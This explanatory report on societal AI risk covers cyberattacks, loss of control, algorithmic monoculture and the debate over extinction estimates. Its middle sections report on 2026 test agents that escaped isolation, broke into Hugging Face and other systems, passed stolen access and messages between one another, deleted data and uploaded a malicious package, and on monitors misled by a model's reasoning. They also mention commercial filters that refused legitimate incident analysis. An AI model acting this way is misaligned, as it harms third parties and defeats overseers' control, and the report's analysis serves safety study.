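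The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a warning on 30 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The article doesn't give a number, so it is hard to judge how much AI has added. The NCSC's annual review counted 1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, but these totals include attacks made without AI.

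On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI since at least October to attack critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* also describes a series of intrusions that officials suspect China-linked hackers carried out with Artex. The targets included an unclassified CIA system, the Agriculture Department and the FBI database that police use for warrants and background checks. China denies involvement, and Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* says the full impact is still unclear.

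So far, the known victims of these attacks are particular organisations and the people whose data they held, so the harm is individual and collective. The backup case came closer to spreading, because one compromise exposed thousands of customers. A breach of a police database threatens a service that everyone relies on. But neither is reported to have stopped a public institution from working.

That is also where the cyber route is weakest, because breaking into many organisations is much easier than keeping an essential service out of action. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* describes two large attacks. An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and EU countries blame on Russia, could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people in winter if it had succeeded. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the company more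 than $260 million directly and hit its suppliers. The article attributes neither attack to AI, so attackers could already threaten harm on this scale without it.

AI could make such attempts more frequent. The NCSC expects somebody to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. But even after a long power cut, there are normally engineers who can restore the supply and a government that can help. A cyberattack alone is therefore more likely to cause a very large but recoverable disaster than to ruin a society, unless it disables several essential services at once and each needs the others to restart.

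### Loss of control

Loss of control can happen without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system able to undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it does and carrying out long plans. The system would also need a tendency to use that ability harmfully, perhaps because training gave it a goal that its developers did not intend. And someone would have to deploy it where it could get the access it needed.

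Operators could still notice what the system was doing, isolate it or shut down the computers it ran on. To harm a whole society, the system would have to keep defeating these measures while companies and governments tried to stop it. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

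In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not enough to cause it. They also reported that models had become better at exploiting loopholes in tests and regularly recognised when they were being tested. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can detect the test. Later that year, companies disclosed what some models had done during tests that gave them real-world access.

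### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model that the company did not intend to release. Both worked as agents that could use computers to carry out long tasks. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

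According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got round these controls and reached the internet from 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold solutions to their test exercises. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its working systems, where they gained administrator-level access to one group of computers and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents in separate tests shared information and stolen access with one another.

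Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish, but the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July. About five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack.

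The harm stayed mostly with Hugging Face, although the agents also attacked one other service and used credentials belonging to outside users. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and confirmed that its own published software was clean. The customer records the agents read contained only technical information about searches, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*. Tampering could have been much worse, because many other organisations download models from the site and might have installed altered versions.

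Safeguards on AI models hindered the response. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading commercial models, but their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody committing one. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

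### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, described break-ins at three organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth in September. In all four incidents, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test wrongly and left the connection open.

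| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Outside organisations |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | The company and its users |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | The owners of the accounts |
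| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public source of software for programmers | 15 systems that installed the package, and a security company whose database the model entered |

The victims in each case were identifiable. The Mythos 5 incident spread furthest because the model used a public channel that programmers worldwide use to install software. It reached only 15 systems, but a malicious change to a popular package could have reached many more.

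Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. Mythos 5 had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

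The researchers also built a simulated version of the task. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models' outputs correctly described the test as a simulation.

Poor isolation does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

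These incidents are evidence for the early steps towards loss of control. Models got past safeguards, did real damage and, in OpenAI's case, worked together without being told to. The evidence is much weaker for the final step, in which a system keeps control when people try to take it back. Hugging Face removed the intruders and rebuilt its systems. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and OpenAI likewise attributed its models' actions to their attempts to solve the tests. Anthropic and OpenAI were examining their own products, although each also brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

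### From near misses to larger disasters

American laws and bills on the most capable AI usually define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. No AI incident reported through the first days of December 2026 had reached that scale, although investigators had not yet established the full effect of the breaches at US agencies. By that definition, the incidents of 2026 were at most near misses, in which some safeguards failed but others, or good luck, kept the harm small.

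A simple count of near misses is very weak evidence about the chance of something worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute reported six incidents between them, and none became a catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance of becoming one, six harmless outcomes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any chance from zero to about 39%. Even this wide range depends on assuming an equal chance for each incident, which is too strong an assumption because the incidents were quite different from one another.

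Near misses are more informative about particular safeguards. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in ten. All three fail together one time in 1,000 if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if a single cause defeats them all. A near miss can reveal such a shared cause before a disaster does.

Anthropic found a case in which the same faulty reasoning would have defeated both a model's own restraint and the system meant to catch it. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model wrote that everything was simulated. Anthropic tested new monitors that look for dangerous behaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the incident because that claim misled them too. A different set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

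A near miss can make the danger look smaller or larger than it is. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack on its own, but when researchers reran it from earlier points, it usually continued. However, for these tests the companies had removed safeguards that they apply to their public products, so the rate of incidents in tests may exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. Anthropic says the filters on one released model would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI says its usual protections would have detected the attack on Hugging Face.

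Companies also have to find near misses before they can count them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of model activity and missed the January incident, which became known only in August. A second search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. This is fairly good evidence about those records, but it doesn't cover other developers or criminals who run models on their own computers.

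These incidents show that models sometimes ignore limits and that skilled agents can break into computers. They are little help in assessing the risk of biological weapons, because they don't show whether a novice could grow a dangerous virus or how far it would spread. To answer those questions, researchers still depend on laboratory studies and the history of epidemics.

Near misses can help prevent a disaster only if somebody recognises them in time, and OpenAI had several chances to do so. On 8 May an agent in training tried and failed to get round the block on internet access. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by leaving messages for one another, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI blocked the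 weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents began to reach the internet through a different flaw.

The missed warnings may have made the model's behaviour worse as well as delaying the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the intrusion. The research model mainly responsible had trained while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. If a company keeps training a model after a near miss without correcting the cause, the training can reinforce the behaviour before the company understands what went wrong.

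## How shared failures and gradual change could harm a society

Some harm from AI may have neither a date nor a single culprit, unlike the intrusion into Hugging Face, which investigators could date to within a few days and trace to one company's models. Thousands of organisations can rely on the same model and all repeat its mistakes, or people can delegate so many small decisions to AI that they lose influence over the large ones. In either case, everyone involved may have acted sensibly, so victims may not know whom to sue and regulators may not know when to step in.

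### Four levels of shared failure

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk, in their sense of the term:

- One widely used model: a flaw affects every organisation that relies on it. A biased language model could distort hiring, lending and the moderation of online content at the same time.
- Several similar models: models trained on similar data, or built in similar ways, fail together. If many banks' models respond to bad news by selling, they drive prices down further.
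- Models built into platforms: a social network's algorithm recommends whatever holds people's attention, and their reactions then shape what it recommends next.
- Models built into institutions: a police force sends officers where old records show the most crime. The officers record more crime there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

When people use the same model or similar ones, failures become correlated, and even a small correlation can make the worst outcome far worse. Building a model into a platform or an institution creates feedback that can make an error grow.

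### How one applicant can fail everywhere

Hiring offers the best data on a shared supplier. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers screened applicants with models from one company, pymetrics. The process worked like this:

1. An applicant plays 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks.
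2. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database.
3. The model gives the applicant a score between 0 and 1. Below 0.5, it does not recommend her.
4. The employer receives about 2,400 applications per position on average, so it is unlikely to consider her any further.
5. She applies elsewhere. For 330 days pymetrics reuses her results, so the next employer's model judges the same games.

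The models rejected about 42% of applications. If ten models did so independently, about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. Among people who applied for ten positions, one in 25 was rejected for all of them. The one-in-6,000 figure is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for this and still found more applicants rejected for every position than chance would produce.

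It is less clear how much of the excess comes from the shared supplier. Some people may be poor candidates for most jobs, and separate human recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections in that experiment looked independent. But the researchers designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

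The software also did not shut anyone out of the whole market. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 models, every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But nobody applies for hundreds of jobs. In a simulation with more realistic choices, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

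The data also show how an average can hide collective harm. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That gap is small enough to pass the usual American test, which a group fails if its success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. When the test is applied to each position separately, about 11% of positions fail it for Black applicants, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

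Even if every employer used the same hiring model, the number of people without work might not rise. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who miss out. Suppose three people compete for two jobs. If both employers use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they use different rankings, one person still goes without a job. When every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out either way.

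This is a good answer to the claim that shared models cause mass unemployment, but people whom employers reject again and again are still harmed. Ten people each out of work for a month will usually cope better than one person out of work for ten months. Hedden and Raghavan are more sympathetic to a different objection, that employers who all use one algorithm lose the benefit of independent judgements and may seldom try unfamiliar kinds of candidate.

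### Different models with the same mistakes

Employers could try to avoid shared failures by choosing different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this would help by comparing the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

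Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, so any good model is likely to choose them. Still, if the pattern continues, models will make fewer errors as they improve, but they will have more of the remaining errors in common.

Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a language model picked at random to choose, around 20% got none, although some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when all the employers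 used the same model, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose between them.

Some pairs of models share far fewer wrong answers than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. For four pairs answering difficult science questions, the rate ranged from 2% to 47%. An organisation choosing a backup model can therefore gain a lot by measuring this overlap first.

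The same applies to an organisation that uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models marking other models' answers overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Such a check is least useful for mistakes that both models make.

### Agents that act for different people

AI agents can also fail as a group because each one serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where people had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In some runs a single agent acted for everyone, while in others each person had a separate agent and the agents could message one another.

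The clinic had no free appointments, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to reschedule someone with a routine appointment. When the facts about each urgent patient arrived over several calls, a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 93% of cases and separate agents in 57%. With Claude Opus 5, the figures were 85% and 70%.

Missing information explains only part of this. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's separate agents missed, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

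In the setting with a shared computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents using GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, although the group usually got more valuable work done when they did.

Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information about a patient no matter who supplied it, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With these simple instructions, Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The simulations used deliberately scarce resources, so they don't show how often such failures happen in real clinics.

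The results also complicate the case for using many separate systems. A single agent that sees every request can coordinate better, but a flaw in it affects everyone who depends on it.

### Errors in platforms and institutions

A chatbot's mistakes can reach many more people once a company builds the chatbot into a search engine or another service they already use. Elections are a concern because someone who is given the wrong deadline and learns of the error too late cannot vote. A wrong answer does harm only if the user relies on it without checking with the election authorities. The risk to an election would be greatest if one popular chatbot gave the same wrong date to everyone in a district.

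Institutions have their own ways of catching errors. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools from two large publishers gave false or misleading information in 17% and 33% of tests. A lawyer can look up the cases these tools cite, and the opposing side has a strong reason to. The courts as an institution would be in danger only if these checks also weakened, for instance if both sides and the judge relied on similar tools.

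### A weakness in shared mathematics

The shared part that fails could also be something other than an AI model, such as the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and that they had promptly told the US government.

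The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are therefore harder to repair than October's PHP flaw, which website owners could fix by installing an update. If an encryption method is mathematically weak, even a perfectly written program that uses it is weak, and everyone has to switch to another method.

A replacement already exists in post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their own systems to it over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

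The companies have kept their methods secret, but they made their discoveries separately, so others may be able to make them too. When that happens, everyone still using the weak cryptography will be exposed at the same time. Insurers similarly worry that one failure in an AI model could bring claims from many customers at once.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

All these failures are limited and people can correct them, but some researchers think such harms could combine into a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. In the decisive kind, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The trigger could be quite modest, and a healthier society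 might have survived it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. Fabricated videos and news have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who become afraid to speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, too fast for most workers to retrain. Regulators already know each of these dangers, but Kasirzadeh adds that they make one another worse. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

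Gradual change could make a society far more fragile with little visible sign, so that it suffers badly from a shock it would once have absorbed. Suppose each disruption causes an average of 0.5 further disruptions. One initial disruption then leads to two in total, including itself. If the average rises to 0.9, the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, the expected total is limited only by how much there is to disrupt.

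Nobody knows what this number is for harms from AI, or whether it is rising. Engineers have seen failures spread through power grids, and financial regulators have seen them spread between banks. The accumulative argument depends on links that are much harder to show, such as whether damage to public debate makes an economy more fragile, and by how much.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow catastrophe that needs no collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas. AI could remove that need, and much of people's influence with it:

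1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most kinds of work. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. People have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from workers. They then have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them.
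4. AI systems create and spread more of the culture. Harmful ideas used to die out if they destroyed the communities that held them, but machines could keep such ideas going.
5. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.
6. People can no longer command resources or influence what happens. In the worst case they cannot secure food and shelter.

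This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system rebelling. It could also begin while people are prospering. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer but control an ever smaller part of the economy. National income would then be a poor guide to whether people were losing control.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to three steps: companies use AI widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. A government could prevent this poverty by giving people an income, but people who depend on payments they cannot earn or enforce might still have little power over that government.

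*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) links gradual loss of control to shared failures. Humanity has been resilient partly because its parts tend to fail for different reasons. It can also lose control through a long series of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. If people delegate to similar models, they give up decisions and also make the remaining institutions more likely to fail together.

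The loss must also be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone does not meet these conditions. Modern cities depend completely on electricity, but their residents can still vote out a government that manages it badly.

### Which links have been observed

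The early links in these chains have more evidence behind them than the later ones.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Organisations delegate decisions to AI and other algorithms | Widespread: over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to Bommasani and colleagues |
| People lose skills they have delegated | Limited: clinicians became slightly worse at finding tumours unaided |
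| AI output shapes culture and later AI models | One clear but minor case, the "Sydney" persona |
| Workers' share of income collapses | Not observed: Kulveit and colleagues put the US share at about 60%, stable for over a century |
| Governments stop needing their citizens | Not observed |
| People permanently lose the means to regain influence | Not observed |

Sydney was an emotionally volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting were enough to make models from other companies behave similarly. The harm was small, but the case shows that a behaviour can spread from one model to others through public culture without anyone planning it.

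Researchers have also looked for loss of influence in ordinary chatbot conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes these cases from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests how one could lead to the other. If people working with AI produce work that departs from human values, and still outcompete people working without it, more of the economy and culture could depart from those values too.

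### Whether people would stop it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out most of the opposition that such changes would provoke. He argues that feedback in both accounts only makes the danger worse. Real societies also correct themselves when workers organise, voters change governments, and people refuse to use a technology they distrust. In terms of the earlier calculation, these reactions reduce the number of further disruptions that each disruption causes.

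Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that each means of resistance depends on the others. Voters might try to protect jobs, for instance, but companies that gain from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on persuading voters or changing the law. Strikes also lose their force once AI can do the strikers' work.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Past opposition to new technology came from people whose labour and taxes their governments needed, and governments would still need both in the early stages of gradual disempowerment. Jedlička's objection is strong for those stages but weaker for a later stage in which most people have already lost their economic importance, and history has no example of such a society.

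Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off serious social conflict before anyone builds it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

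## Whether claims of society-wide harm are too speculative

In September 2026, predictions of an AI disaster became the subject of a national political dispute in the United States. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace.

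*I am the Hoax Buster* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax. Five days later he announced an "AI Force" and said that the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with anything bad, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said that a pause "would hand the frontier to China", as Financial Express' *From ‘hoax’ to ‘AI Force’* (2026) reports. Sacks is objecting to one response to the danger, and he could be right even if the danger is real.

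People call the danger itself speculative for different reasons. Some think nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt, suspect AI companies of issuing warnings for their own benefit, or worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. These objections are largely independent, so a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

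### Probabilities without a track record

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his sums. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can estimate a probability from how often similar events have happened, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe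 the result as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification" in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays.

Surveys of experts give this objection some support. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) notes that people often cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. In a larger 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, answers depended on the wording. The median answer was 5% when the question was about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other respondents were given a version that named people's inability to control AI as the cause, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is narrower and so cannot be more likely than the first, which means at least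 some of these answers were not careful estimates.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method, a tournament with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They made forecasts alone and then spent months arguing in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

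Nobody can score those answers yet, but the deadlines for some of the participants' shorter-term forecasts have passed. The experts put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 9%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. An AI system did so in July 2025. Both groups therefore seem to have underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so, though they could still be right about how dangerous it will be.

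People in or close to the industry have given higher figures. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports an earlier estimate by Amodei. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports two figures given in September 2026 by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

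| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Machine-learning researchers (median) | An outcome such as extinction, if AI reaches human level | Not stated | 5% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | 4% |
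| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |

These people's estimates differ partly because they were estimating different things. Humanity could lose control of AI without dying out, and things could go very badly in many other ways. But the superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question after months of discussion, and their median estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

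Christiano returned to the subject in three public lectures in Toronto in November. In the first, which 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He had no quantitative model or set of comparable events, so he called any number a subjective opinion. But he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he did not expect them to go that fast.

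Such conditions are easily lost. In his introduction to the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin first gives the 50% figure as a possibility if people take no significant extra precautions. He then writes of bringing the risk "down from 50%", as if that were Christiano's estimate of the present danger. It is also unclear whether Christiano had become more worried since September, because someone who thinks there is a 15% chance of a takeover could reasonably call that a high risk.

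### What follows from not knowing the probability

Christiano and the critics both think that no reliable calculation supports the numbers, but they disagree about what a government should do without one.

People often mistake an unmeasured probability for a small one. Calling a risk low is an estimate that needs as much support as putting it at 10%, and if the lack of past cases rules out high estimates, it also rules out low ones. An essay in Undark makes this mistake when it calls the risk of AI destroying civilisation low on the grounds that there is no obvious path from current models to an AI with hostile intent.

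A figure can sound low without being reassuring. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly. Britain's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Extinction would be only about four times less likely than that, and would kill about 160 million times as many people.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate far closer to the engineers'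 estimate than to the managers' target.

The shuttle comparison is limited because engineers had built the boosters and studied how the seals behaved, whereas nobody has built AI that could take over the world. Price accepts that expertise was much clearer in the shuttle's case. He suggests about one in 10 million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. No developer could show that a new technology meets this limit, so a government that applied it literally would have to ban advanced AI and probably other technologies.

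Price's principle is a better reason to investigate a danger than to pass a particular law, because large stakes cannot make a story credible. Suppose a government gave every extinction story a probability of at least one in a million. With eight billion people alive, each story would count as at least 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone could demand action by inventing another. Someone could just as easily invent the opposite story, in which delaying AI leaves humanity without a cure for some future plague. If both stories rest only on imagination, they give the government no reason to prefer one policy over another.

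Price acknowledges this problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, but thinks it does not arise for AI because experts' estimates of the risk are far from tiny. That answer relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. A stronger answer is that the risk from AI, unlike an invented story, has evidence behind it, because people have observed some of the steps towards a disaster, as in the intrusion into Hugging Face.

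This also means looking at each pathway separately, as two writers on environmental policy recommend in *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal. They criticise a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. It found extinction plausible if an AI secretly produced huge quantities of very powerful greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could not also build more warheads.

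They conclude that extinction is the wrong test for AI safety, and that governments should focus on catastrophes people could plausibly cause with AI. This seems right for most legislation. A lawmaker deciding whether a company should test its model for help with biological weapons needs to know whether the model could help kill thousands of people. The chance that nobody would survive matters much less to that decision, though it may matter a great deal to how much a society should spend on avoiding the worst case.

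### Whether society will have time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection, which does not depend on the quality of anyone's forecasts. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades.

They distinguish several stages between a new AI method and its effects on society. Researchers invent the method, companies turn it into products, people and organisations adopt them, and then working practices and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital, for instance, cannot benefit from a better model until a suitable product exists, staff have learned to use it, and managers have settled who is responsible for its mistakes.

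In a September 2025 follow-up on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they apply this to risk. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so governments and organisations have many opportunities to step in. They don't think AI that can improve its own design would change this, because the main obstacles to deployment lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still uses equipment from the mid-20th century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

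Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a reader can accept their view of the economy without accepting their view of safety. Many researchers believe that safe AI depends on alignment, which means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without alignment by limiting what a system can do and access, and that this does not look particularly hard.

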